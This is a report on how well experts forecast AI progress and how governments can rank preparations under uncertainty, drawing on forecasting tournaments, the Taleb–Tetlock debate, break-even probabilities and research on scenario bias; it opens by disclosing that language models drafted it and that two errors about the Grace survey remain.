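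Language models drafted most of this review. The human researchers gave them outlines, checked facts and citations, and revised the text, correcting some references to papers that did not exist. At least two mistakes about Grace and colleagues' survey remained. In one place the review gives an older, easier definition of high-level machine intelligence, under which machines need only carry out most professions as well as a typical person. It also says that the 2116 date required economic deployment, although Grace and colleagues had told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Both mistakes make the 69-year gap look more reasonable than it is, but they don't change the ranking of signals.

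### Forecasts that can be scored

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The tournament also included short-range questions, partly to find out whether people who were accurate about the near future held particular views about the distant future. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

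| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

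On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. A year later, in July 2026, several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). Still, the errors on the four questions are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because all four questions depended on how fast language models would improve.

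The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not simply doubt new technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

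Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the rule either. Many of the questions suited simple rules because they concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

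Short-range accuracy also did not show whose long-run views to trust, because the most accurate participants were no more or less worried about human extinction than the least accurate. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion with incentives to persuade barely changed either group's views.

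A later group did better on test scores. The AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers and expected rapid progress: half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. The results appear in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Measure | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result |
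|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
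| Americans naming computers or technological change as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were useful, though some respondents had the advantage of knowing that OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score to 24% around the time the survey opened. Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were worse. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from "medium" to "high" for the risk that its models could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, which it did within the year.

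By late 2026, AI progress had exceeded many of the newer forecasts too. The writer Benjamin Todd, a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, scored his own predictions and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In August 2025 he had forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, a more optimistic forecast than most of the panel's. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues' review still listed FrontierMath among the tests on which the best models were well below expert level.

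Forecasters made a larger error about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million award. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem of this kind. According to Todd, over 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035, although that question also required the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that in September 2026 about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow, within 88 hours.

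It was easier to predict whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem within two years than to predict when it would solve one. In Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023), forecasters gave almost no chance of a solution before July 2025, and they were right. Most people who were asked for the date of a solution were wrong by a decade or more.

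### Which way the errors ran

Most experts and superforecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do and how much money it would earn. Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he did not know whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. The same amount of progress that raises a score from 2% to 4% can later raise it from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects the same few points each year will guess far too low.

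Some public figures made the opposite mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four of five settled predictions as misses, including Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site chooses the most prominent predictions, so they are not a fair sample of forecasts. Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

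A government that planned around the median expert's forecast of AI abilities would have prepared too late several times in the past three years. It should at least test its plans against faster progress than the median forecast, and review them more than once a year. The International AI Safety Report, an annual review for governments, needed two updates in 2025 because AI was changing too fast for a yearly schedule.

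But most of these errors come from one period of unusually fast progress, and the same habits would produce errors in the other direction if progress slowed, so officials should not simply move every expert date closer. Errors in predicting test scores also don't show that AGI is near. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected them later. Someone can correctly predict high test scores and still doubt that the tests measure what matters.

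### What forecasters can predict

Forecasters do best when they extend a trend in a measured quantity over a short period. The computing power used to train the leading models, for example, has grown between fourfold and sixfold a year since 2010, so a planner can be fairly confident that the next models will use much more. The size of the increase is less certain. Over three years, fourfold annual growth would multiply computing power by 64, and sixfold growth would multiply it by 216.

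A trend can also continue in the same direction but change speed. From 2019 to 2025, the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time doubled about every seven months, according to METR's measurements. Extending that trend from 4 minutes in March 2024 would have given a forecast of about 40 minutes for February 2026. The Government Office for Science's figure for that month was 12 hours, 18 times the forecast, which implies that the length had doubled about every three months.

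Even very short-term forecasts can have this problem. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast a stricter version of the measure, in which AI must succeed 80% of the time. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

AI may make good short-range forecasts much cheaper. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. He says researchers still need to learn how well the systems do on other kinds, including conditional forecasts, which estimate how much one event, such as a new policy, would change the chance of another.

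### Which decisions need a date

Some decisions, such as hiring people to test AI systems, hardly depend on when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues also favor steady funding for research, training and computing facilities. These take years to build, and stopping and starting whenever forecasts change would waste money.

Other policies depend on an assumed timeline, even if no one states it. Strict safety requirements that slow useful products now are easier to justify if dangerous systems are a few years away than if they are decades away. A government that waits for job losses before helping workers assumes the losses will come slowly enough for it to respond. If the leaders of AI companies are right that AGI will arrive within a few years, many preparations will not be ready in time, so officials would have to start with the ones they can finish quickly.

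The median date is often the wrong one to use for projects with a long lead time. Suppose a government starts a school reform in 2027 and the first pupils to benefit will leave school in 2039. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. That makes roughly a one in five chance that AGI arrives before those pupils leave, even though the experts' median date is 2050.

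## Can preparations be ranked without probabilities?

The standard way to rank dangers is to multiply the chance of each one by the harm it would do. A 1% chance of 50 billion in damage is an expected loss of 0.5 billion, which officials can compare with the cost of prevention. But AI experts disagree about the chance of a catastrophe, and often about its size too.

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who studies extreme events, thinks that forecasts of these events are misleading and that governments should take precautions based on how bad the worst cases could be. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, thinks that people who choose between precautions are already estimating probabilities, whether or not they admit it.

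### Why an average can mislead

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned that governments were making drastic decisions without reliable data. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) replied that better data would not produce the kind of forecast he wanted, because pandemic deaths have a fat-tailed distribution, in which rare extreme events account for much of the total harm. Adult height does not have a fat tail, so adding the tallest person in the world to a sample of 1,000 people hardly changes the average. A single pandemic, however, can kill more people than all the others in a sample combined.

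Statisticians describe the tail with a number called the tail exponent, usually written α. A smaller exponent means a fatter tail. For very large x, the chance of an event larger than x is roughly proportional to x to the power of −α. Doubling x therefore cuts that chance to a quarter if α is 2, to half if α is 1, and to about 71% if α is 0.5.

When the exponent is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average. If the exponent is exactly 1, we can group pandemics by size, with each group covering sizes twice as large as the one before. Each group has half as many pandemics as the last, but they kill twice as many people each, so every group adds the same amount to the average. There is no largest group, so the sum of these amounts grows without limit. In real data, the average jumps whenever a pandemic sets a new record, and it does not settle as more cases are added.

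Cirillo and Taleb had earlier studied 72 pandemics and estimated a tail exponent below 1, which implies an infinite average death toll. But a pandemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so the true average must be finite. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues that analysts can treat a quantity with such a high upper limit as if it had no limit.

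Even where an average exists, collecting enough observations to estimate it may take longer than a lifetime. An exponent of about 1.13 gives the pattern in which 20% of cases account for 80% of the total. Taleb and colleagues calculate that estimating this average as reliably as 30 observations would for a bell curve takes about a hundred trillion observations. As a rule of thumb, they regard anything with an exponent of 2.5 or less as impossible to forecast in practice.

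They also give a milder example, a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. In their version, 85% of observations fall below the mean, and half fall below 13% of it. If the mean were 100,000 deaths per outbreak, half of all outbreaks would kill fewer than 13,000 people. A planner who had seen only a few outbreaks would probably greatly underestimate their danger. A forecast of 13,000 deaths would describe the typical outbreak but leave hospitals unprepared for the ones that cause most of the deaths. A forecast of 100,000 would be right on average but too high 85% of the time, so critics could usually call it exaggerated.

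Fat tails often come from compounding growth. An outbreak that grows continuously at 10% a day multiplies about 400-fold in 60 days. At 8% it multiplies about 120-fold, and at 12% about 1,340-fold. If 8% and 12% are equally likely, the average result is about 730-fold, nearly twice the result at the average rate of 10%. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore raises the expected number of deaths, even when the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

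### Precaution without a forecast

Taleb and colleagues conclude that governments should plan for rare, extreme events. They cite the Netherlands, where engineers design dykes for extreme sea levels, including some worse than any on record, without needing to know when the next flood will come. For dangers that could destroy a whole society, they would reverse the usual burden of proof and ask for evidence of no harm before allowing a risk. In their view, more uncertainty strengthens the case for acting, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off the plane before takeoff.

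They also reject ordinary cost-benefit analysis for risks of ruin. If each round of Russian roulette pays survivors $1 million, the average prize per round is more than $800,000, but a player who keeps playing will die. Their advice on pandemics was less drastic than this example suggests. They wanted governments to quarantine travellers early, limit events where one person could infect many, and promote masks, all of which cost little compared with an uncontrolled outbreak. They regarded lockdowns as a consequence of neglecting those measures.

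They apply this reasoning only to harms that spread and multiply through a system. Car crashes do not qualify, because one crash does not spread to other drivers. Some dangers from AI might qualify, because people can copy software without limit and one flaw can expose every company that uses the same program. Cirillo and Taleb estimated their exponent from 72 pandemics, but there is no comparable list of AI catastrophes, so anyone who puts AI in the fat-tailed class is arguing from how the technology works or from its resemblance to something else.

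### The chance of a disaster and its size

Most questions in forecasting tournaments are about whether something will happen. Taleb thinks skill at answering them is a poor guide to real losses, and illustrates this with a trader who tells his manager that the market will probably go up. The manager is furious when he learns that the trader has bet on a fall. But suppose the market has an 80% chance of rising by 1 and a 20% chance of falling by 10. The average change is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the trader can be right to bet on a fall even though a rise is more likely.

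The chance that an event passes a threshold is the poorest guide to its expected harm when the distribution has a fat tail. If the tail exponent α is above 1, the average size of events beyond a high threshold is the threshold multiplied by α/(α − 1). With an exponent of 1.15, pandemics that kill more than one million people kill 7.7 million on average. With an exponent of 1.05, they kill 21 million. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the chance of such a pandemic and still disagree almost threefold about its expected harm. Under a bell curve, events beyond a very high threshold are usually only a little larger than the threshold, so the chance of passing it is a much better guide to the harm.

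The chance of a disaster can also fall while the expected harm rises. If a country used to have ten large accidents a century that killed 1,000 people each, and now has five that kill 10,000 each, accidents are half as likely but deaths per century have risen from 10,000 to 50,000. A forecaster who correctly reported the lower chance would make the country sound safer.

Taleb doubts a well-known finding in psychology, that people overestimate rare risks such as botulism and tornadoes. Someone who gives a high estimate may be thinking about how bad the event would be as well as how often it happens. Such an estimate is a poor measure of frequency, but it may be a sensible guide to what to worry about.

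### The price of false alarms

Taleb and colleagues called the superforecasting research a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that they had never tried to measure extreme risks. An American intelligence research agency had paid for the forecasting tournaments to improve analysts' answers to questions that would soon be resolved, such as whether a government would fall within the year. The organisers chose events that experts thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the superforecasting team's average Brier scores, which measure forecasting error, were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors.

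Their main argument uses signal detection theory, a way of measuring how well people distinguish real signals from noise. If forecasters give every possible threat a danger score, real threats tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. Officials choose a score above which they will raise the alarm. A lower threshold catches more real threats but also causes more false alarms. Better forecasters separate the two groups more, so officials can catch the same number of real threats with fewer false alarms. But as long as the groups overlap, someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a real threat.

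Tetlock and colleagues drew illustrative curves for skilled and ordinary forecasters, based roughly on tournament results. To see what the rates on these curves would mean in practice, suppose a government has a list of 1,000 candidate threats, of which 20 are real.

| Real threats caught | False-alarm rate, skilled forecasters | False-alarm rate, ordinary forecasters | False alarms, skilled | False alarms, ordinary |
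|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (10 of 20) | 16% | 31% | 157 | 304 |
| 84% (about 17) | 50% | 67% | 490 | 657 |
| 99% (about 20) | 90% | 96% | 882 | 941 |

At the 84% setting, skilled forecasters catch about 17 real threats and raise 490 false alarms, so about one alarm in 30 is real. Ordinary forecasters would raise 167 more false alarms to catch the same 17.

In the table, skilled forecasters who move from the 50% setting to the more cautious 84% setting catch about seven more real threats but raise 333 more false alarms, or 49 for each extra catch. Moving from 84% to 99% adds about 131 false alarms for each extra catch. A government that thinks missing a real threat is 100 times as bad as responding to a false one should therefore choose 84% from these three settings. If a missed threat could end civilisation, 99% looks better, but the government would then be preparing for about 902 of the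 1,000 threats and would barely be prioritising among them.

Tetlock and colleagues think that Taleb's side has to make this choice too. It limits precaution to a certain class of risks and dismisses others as frivolous, so they say it is already sorting likely dangers from unlikely ones. If nobody may sort them, they argue, any group with a frightening enough story can veto a technology, such as genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. They agree that societies should do much more contingency planning, but warn that it "becomes very expensive very fast". They ask what a prudent American president would have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether the president would have been more likely to act if the briefers had a known record of accuracy.

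### The rejoinder

In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) answered that a better estimate of an event's probability does not show how large the event will be. A "war" can kill 200 people or a million. They also showed that a small error in a probability can produce a very large error in the estimated size. With a tail exponent of 0.5, an event half as likely is four times as large. A planner who wants to prepare for all but the worst 1% of cases, but underestimates the probability by half, may therefore prepare for a disaster a quarter of the right size.

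Taleb's side doubted that small improvements in forecasts matter to anyone, and asked whether revising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make a difference in any practical situation. Some of the exchange was less useful. Tetlock's side had challenged Taleb to publish the results of his investment strategies, and Taleb's side asked why superforecasters were not rich. The two sides also disagreed about whether a paper that Taleb and Tetlock wrote together in 2013 had called their methods complementary.

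Taleb and colleagues also rejected the language of false alarms, which they consider useful in medicine but not in insurance. A fire policy is not a false alarm just because the house didn't burn down. But insurers still consider how likely a fire is, charging more for houses that are more likely to burn and refusing to cover some. The tail exponent can't tell them this likelihood, because it describes how much rarer large events are than smaller ones of the same kind, not how often the smaller ones happen. Two dangers can have the same exponent even if one is a thousand times as frequent as the other. A government that can afford only one precaution would want to know which danger is more frequent.

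Taleb's argument is strong against relying on a single number, or on the chance of an event without its size, but it is less useful for choosing between several dangers that could all be catastrophic. Tetlock's method suits that choice better, provided that people can estimate the probabilities of rare events at all.

### Skill at rare events

Tetlock and colleagues admit that nobody had tested whether their ways of selecting and training forecasters work for extreme risks. They expect the benefits to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and do not know at what point the benefits stop being worthwhile. The example of 1,000 threats may therefore understate the number of false alarms, because their curves describe questions with chances between 10% and 90%, while only 2% of the threats in the example are real.

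The 2022 existential risk tournament was partly an attempt to fill this gap, but its most important questions are still unresolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both experts and superforecasters expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030. The institute is waiting to score those forecasts and the ones about nuclear weapons causing significant casualties.

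Researchers can get answers sooner by using simulated worlds. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 AI models on a version of the computer game *SimCity*. They paused each city, gave the models a report on its condition, and asked for the chances of various events, including rare ones. They then ran the same city forward 1,000 times with different random numbers to get a close estimate of each event's true probability, which is impossible in the real world because events can't be rerun.

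Every model overestimated the chance of the rare events. The true chance averaged 1.5%, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. None did better than a rule of answering 5% every time, although that rule was chosen with the knowledge that all the questions concerned rare events. More capable models overestimated less. Lee and colleagues mostly ran the models with as little reasoning as the settings allowed, and found that the size of the error depended on how they asked the question, so the results may understate what AI forecasters can do. The results also don't show how human forecasters would have performed.

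Forecasters can also underestimate the pace of progress, as they usually have with AI. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before it did.

If forecasters overestimated every rare danger by the same factor, officials could still put the dangers in the right order, but they would spend money preparing for too many of them. This would happen, for example, if forecasters gave a 10% chance to every danger with a true chance of 1%, and a 20% chance to every danger with a true chance of 2%.

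### How much probability a decision needs

The cost table for the imaginary government shows that officials may need only a rough estimate. If we leave out the future with fast progress and no incident, either progress is slow or there is a serious incident, and *p* is the chance of the incident.

Waiting costs nothing if progress is slow and 100 billion if there is an incident, so its expected cost in billions is 100*p*, where *p* is the probability of an incident. Response capacity costs 10 billion if progress is slow and 40 billion if there is an incident, so its expected cost is 10(1 − *p*) + 40*p*, or 10 + 30*p*. Capacity is cheaper than waiting when 10 + 30*p* is less than 100*p*, so the break-even probability is 1 in 7, or about 14%. By the same method, strict limits have an expected cost of 40 − 10*p* and become cheaper than capacity only when *p* passes 3 in 4.

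So an official who thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious incident and one who thinks there is a 70% chance should vote for the same budget, and they don't need to settle their disagreement about AI first. Much of the disagreement among experts may also make no difference to what should be done, but nobody can tell without working out the break-even points.

Break-even points also answer Taleb's question about the South China Sea. In this table, moving an estimate from 12% to 17% changes the best choice because it crosses 1 in 7 (about 14%), while moving it from 15% to 17% does not. An error as large as the worst one in the simulated cities would also matter. If the true chance were 1.5% but the forecast were 30%, capacity would look cheaper than waiting, even though its expected cost would be about 10.5 billion, compared with 1.5 billion for waiting.

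### Adding one more scenario

The minimax regret rule, which picked response capacity, appeared to avoid all this because it needs no probabilities. But an official could add a fourth future, in which AI agents cause a catastrophe in several countries at once. In that future, waiting costs 1,000 billion, capacity costs 900 billion and strict limits cost 300 billion.

| Option | Largest regret in the first three futures | Cost in the fourth future | Regret in the fourth future | Largest regret in all four |
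|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 70 | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |
| Build response capacity | 10 | 900 | 600 | 600 |
| Strict limits now | 40 | 300 | 0 | 40 |

The rule now picks strict limits, and would do so whether the chance of the catastrophe were one in ten or one in a billion, because the calculation doesn't include that chance. If the only alternative to the catastrophe is slow progress, strict limits have the lowest expected cost only when the chance of catastrophe is above about 5%. If the chance were one in a million, they would almost certainly cost 40 billion more than waiting, to avoid an expected loss of about 700,000.

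An opponent of strict limits could reverse the result by adding a fifth future, in which a new disease spreads and AI agents in hospitals would have found a treatment if the law had allowed them in. Waiting and capacity would each cost 300 billion, and strict limits would cost 1,000 billion. The largest regret of strict limits would rise to 700 billion, and capacity would again rank first under the rule.

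The government could reasonably refuse to list one of these stories because it is too far-fetched, but that is a judgement about probability. The choice of scenarios then influences how preparations are ranked, as explicit probabilities would. Any strategy that planners call robust also depends on this choice, because it is robust only across the futures they thought worth including. Planners who prefer not to use numbers can still record which scenarios they left out and why, so that other people can challenge the choice.

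### The 2001 dispute over climate scenarios

Climate researchers argued publicly about this question in 2001. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, had published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions. The panel treated them as equally valid and assigned them no probabilities. Its next assessment used the scenarios to project global warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

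Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* that officials could not judge the danger without knowing how likely the high figures were. If the experts who had built the scenarios did not supply probabilities, he argued, readers who knew much less would make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal that natural scientists can base probabilities on repeated measurements. Emissions, they wrote, depend on how people, technologies and governments develop, and there are no comparable measurements of that. They feared that officials would accept spurious expert opinion in place of real uncertainty.

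Readers who did try to treat the scenarios equally could reach different probabilities depending only on how they grouped them. The panel had sorted the scenarios into four families, one of which described rapid economic growth and had three main variants. Someone who gave each family the same weight would put the chance of the rapid-growth family at 25%. Counting its three variants separately would make six equally weighted groups and raise that chance to 50%.

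Schneider was right that leaving out probabilities does not stop readers from using them. But Grübler and Nakicenovic pointed out that future emissions depend partly on what governments do after reading about them, so an unconditional probability would include a forecast of the readers' own decisions. The same is true of AI. Conditional probabilities avoid some of this difficulty. The British AI scenarios, for example, could have included estimates of how likely each one was if the British government did not intervene, although those estimates would still have required guesses about what companies and other governments would do.

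### Putting probabilities on signposts

Planners can also assign probabilities to smaller events that could lead to each scenario, rather than to the scenarios themselves. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) proposed this in *A Better Crystal Ball* to combine scenario planning with forecasting, since they found each inadequate alone. RAND's four possible futures for China in 2050, from "triumphant" to "imploding", covered such a wide range that they gave American officials little help in choosing a strategy. Forecasters could answer precise questions about the coming months, but their accuracy fell towards random guessing at three to five years, and the questions were too narrow to show how much of a threat China would be.

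They proposed a cluster of short-range questions for each scenario. For "triumphant China", they suggested asking whether China would control a particular disputed island by the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its international television network would have more viewers in Africa than Voice of America. Any single answer would be only weak evidence, but if all the forecasts moved in the same direction, officials would have a reason to reconsider their strategy before the events happened.

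Intelligence agencies have long watched for warning signs such as troop movements. Scoblic and Tetlock think question clusters improve on this because precise wording leaves analysts less room to see what they expect to see, and a varied set of questions keeps one striking event from counting for too much. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) gives a simpler example from the pandemic. If forecasters doubted that an effective vaccine could be ready by the following spring, a company should give more weight to the scenario in which the disruption lasted for years.

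Using a signpost to judge which scenario is unfolding requires care. Suppose officials think the British scenarios *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier* are equally likely and ignore the others. They estimate an 80% chance in *Open Frontier*, and a 20% chance in *Slow Burn*, that a freely available model will match today's best model on a certain hacking test within a year. If this happens, the probability of *Open Frontier* rises from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. Officials can score forecasts of whether it will happen, but not those two conditional estimates, because they describe what would happen in imaginary worlds.

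In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) responded to six commentaries on their proposal. Several commentators doubted that the two methods could be combined under deep uncertainty. Question clusters only partly meet this objection, because they work for the parts of a scenario that appear early and can be defined exactly, and a catastrophe might not be preceded by any such events.

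### Integrated strategic forecasting

In 2026 RAND and Metaculus published a more detailed procedure, called integrated strategic forecasting. It has five steps:

1. Planners agree with the people who will use the work on the topic, the time period and the decisions at stake.
2. They write scenarios, break them down into the forces that drive them and the signals that would show those forces at work, and turn the signals into questions that forecasters can answer.
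3. They arrange the questions on a map that links each one to its signal and driving force, and decide which matter most.
4. As forecasts change, they use them to revise the scenarios. A surprising answer prompts them to check the assumptions behind the whole set.
5. They brief officials on the revised scenarios, ideally in time for the next budget or planning cycle, and start again.

In the second step, planners choose questions by the value of the information the answers would provide. The imaginary government can judge that value using its break-even point. If it now puts the chance of a serious incident at 10%, a question whose answer could raise that estimate only to 12% is not worth paying for, because waiting would still be the cheapest option. A question whose answer could raise the estimate to 30% may be worth a great deal.

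The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since closed, had already used a similar method. Its *Issue Decomposition* describes a process, developed by the company Cultivate Labs, for breaking broad issues into questions that forecasters could answer. The process was meant to serve both analysts who wanted detail and senior officials who wanted the larger picture. Several thousand people submitted forecasts, and RAND used the combined estimates in its research.

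The method's use in practice does not show that it improves decisions, and the evidence on its parts is mixed. Short-range forecasting has a good record, but revising one forecast in light of another event is harder. Lee and colleagues also used a strategy game in which they told AI models one true fact about the future and let them change their forecasts. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction about nine times in ten, but they misjudged how far to move them so often that the new forecasts were, on average, no better than the old ones. Planners face a similar task when they revise a scenario after passing a signpost.

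AI has at least made the method cheaper to try. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would give some planning teams scenarios alone and others the same scenarios with question clusters, then compare the quality of their decisions.

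## Do scenarios improve judgement or distort it?

A detailed scenario tends to make the events in it seem more likely, so scenarios are a poor way to estimate probabilities. But most planners write scenarios to test their plans. Some evidence, mostly from small or uncontrolled studies, suggests that people who work through several scenarios choose more flexible plans.

### Why detail misleads

Even if each step of a ten-step story has a 90% chance, instead of the 80% in the earlier example, the whole story has only about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of coming true, assuming the steps are independent. Adding an eleventh step at 90% lowers that to 31%. Yet the eleventh step may be the one that convinces readers, because it explains how one event led to another.

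The chance that two things both happen can never be higher than the chance that one of them happens. Psychologists call breaking this rule the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested for it in 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of that suspension *and* a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, even though the first group's question covered a suspension with or without an invasion.

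The table shows this result and two others. Students answered the question about the flood.

| Event in 1983 | Estimate for the event alone | Added cause | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes the flood | 3.1% |

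People asked only about the break in relations had to think of a reason for it themselves. The others were given the invasion as a reason, and probably judged how well it would explain the break instead of how likely it was that both would happen.

Simple changes to a question can reduce the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. About 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. When the question described 100 men and asked how many belonged to each group, only 25% made the mistake. That share fell to 11% when students also had to say how many of the men were over 55. Some psychologists think that part of the original error is a misunderstanding, because "probable" can also mean "plausible", and that counting people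 removes the ambiguity.

Readers could use the same trick on the blackout story from the start of this report. Out of 100 possible futures, in how many do criminals use AI agents to attack the power companies? In how many of those does the first company to notice keep quiet for two days? The second number cannot be larger than the first.

Stories can also make people underestimate a danger. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people overrate outcomes that need a chain of likely steps and underrate outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways. A plan with ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, fails 65% of the time, although no single failure is likely. A reader of the blackout story may similarly overestimate the chance of that particular attack and give too little thought to other causes of a blackout. Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating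 the imagination and showing that an outcome was possible, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

### Imagining an event

Imagining an event can make people think it is more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season match, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

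Later researchers found similar effects in other settings. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reviews experiments in which people explained why a psychiatric patient might later kill himself or join the Peace Corps, or why they themselves might do well on a puzzle. Explaining the outcome made it seem more likely, even though people knew it was hypothetical. In one study, people who had been asked to explain a theory were still more confident in it a week later. Imagining an event repeatedly also seems to make it more plausible. In *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* (2015), 22 people rated future events they had imagined often as slightly more plausible than those they had imagined less often (2.93 against 2.60).

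Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, and the usual explanation is that people judge likelihood partly by how easily an event comes to mind. If so, trying to imagine an event that is hard to picture should make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues found this with an invented disease. Students who imagined catching it thought it more likely if its symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches, and less likely if they were vague. Readers may therefore worry more about an AI catastrophe described through familiar events, such as a failed payment network, than about an equally likely one that is hard to picture.

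Considering a second outcome can remove much of the bias. In three experiments, Hirt and Markman asked some people to explain one possible outcome and others to explain two. The second group made less biased judgements, even when the second outcome was not the opposite of the first, because they then thought of further possibilities themselves. This worked only if the second outcome seemed plausible. Scenario planners have long given this as a reason for using several scenarios, and the experiments support them, provided that every scenario seems plausible.

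### Tetlock's experts and the break-up of Canada

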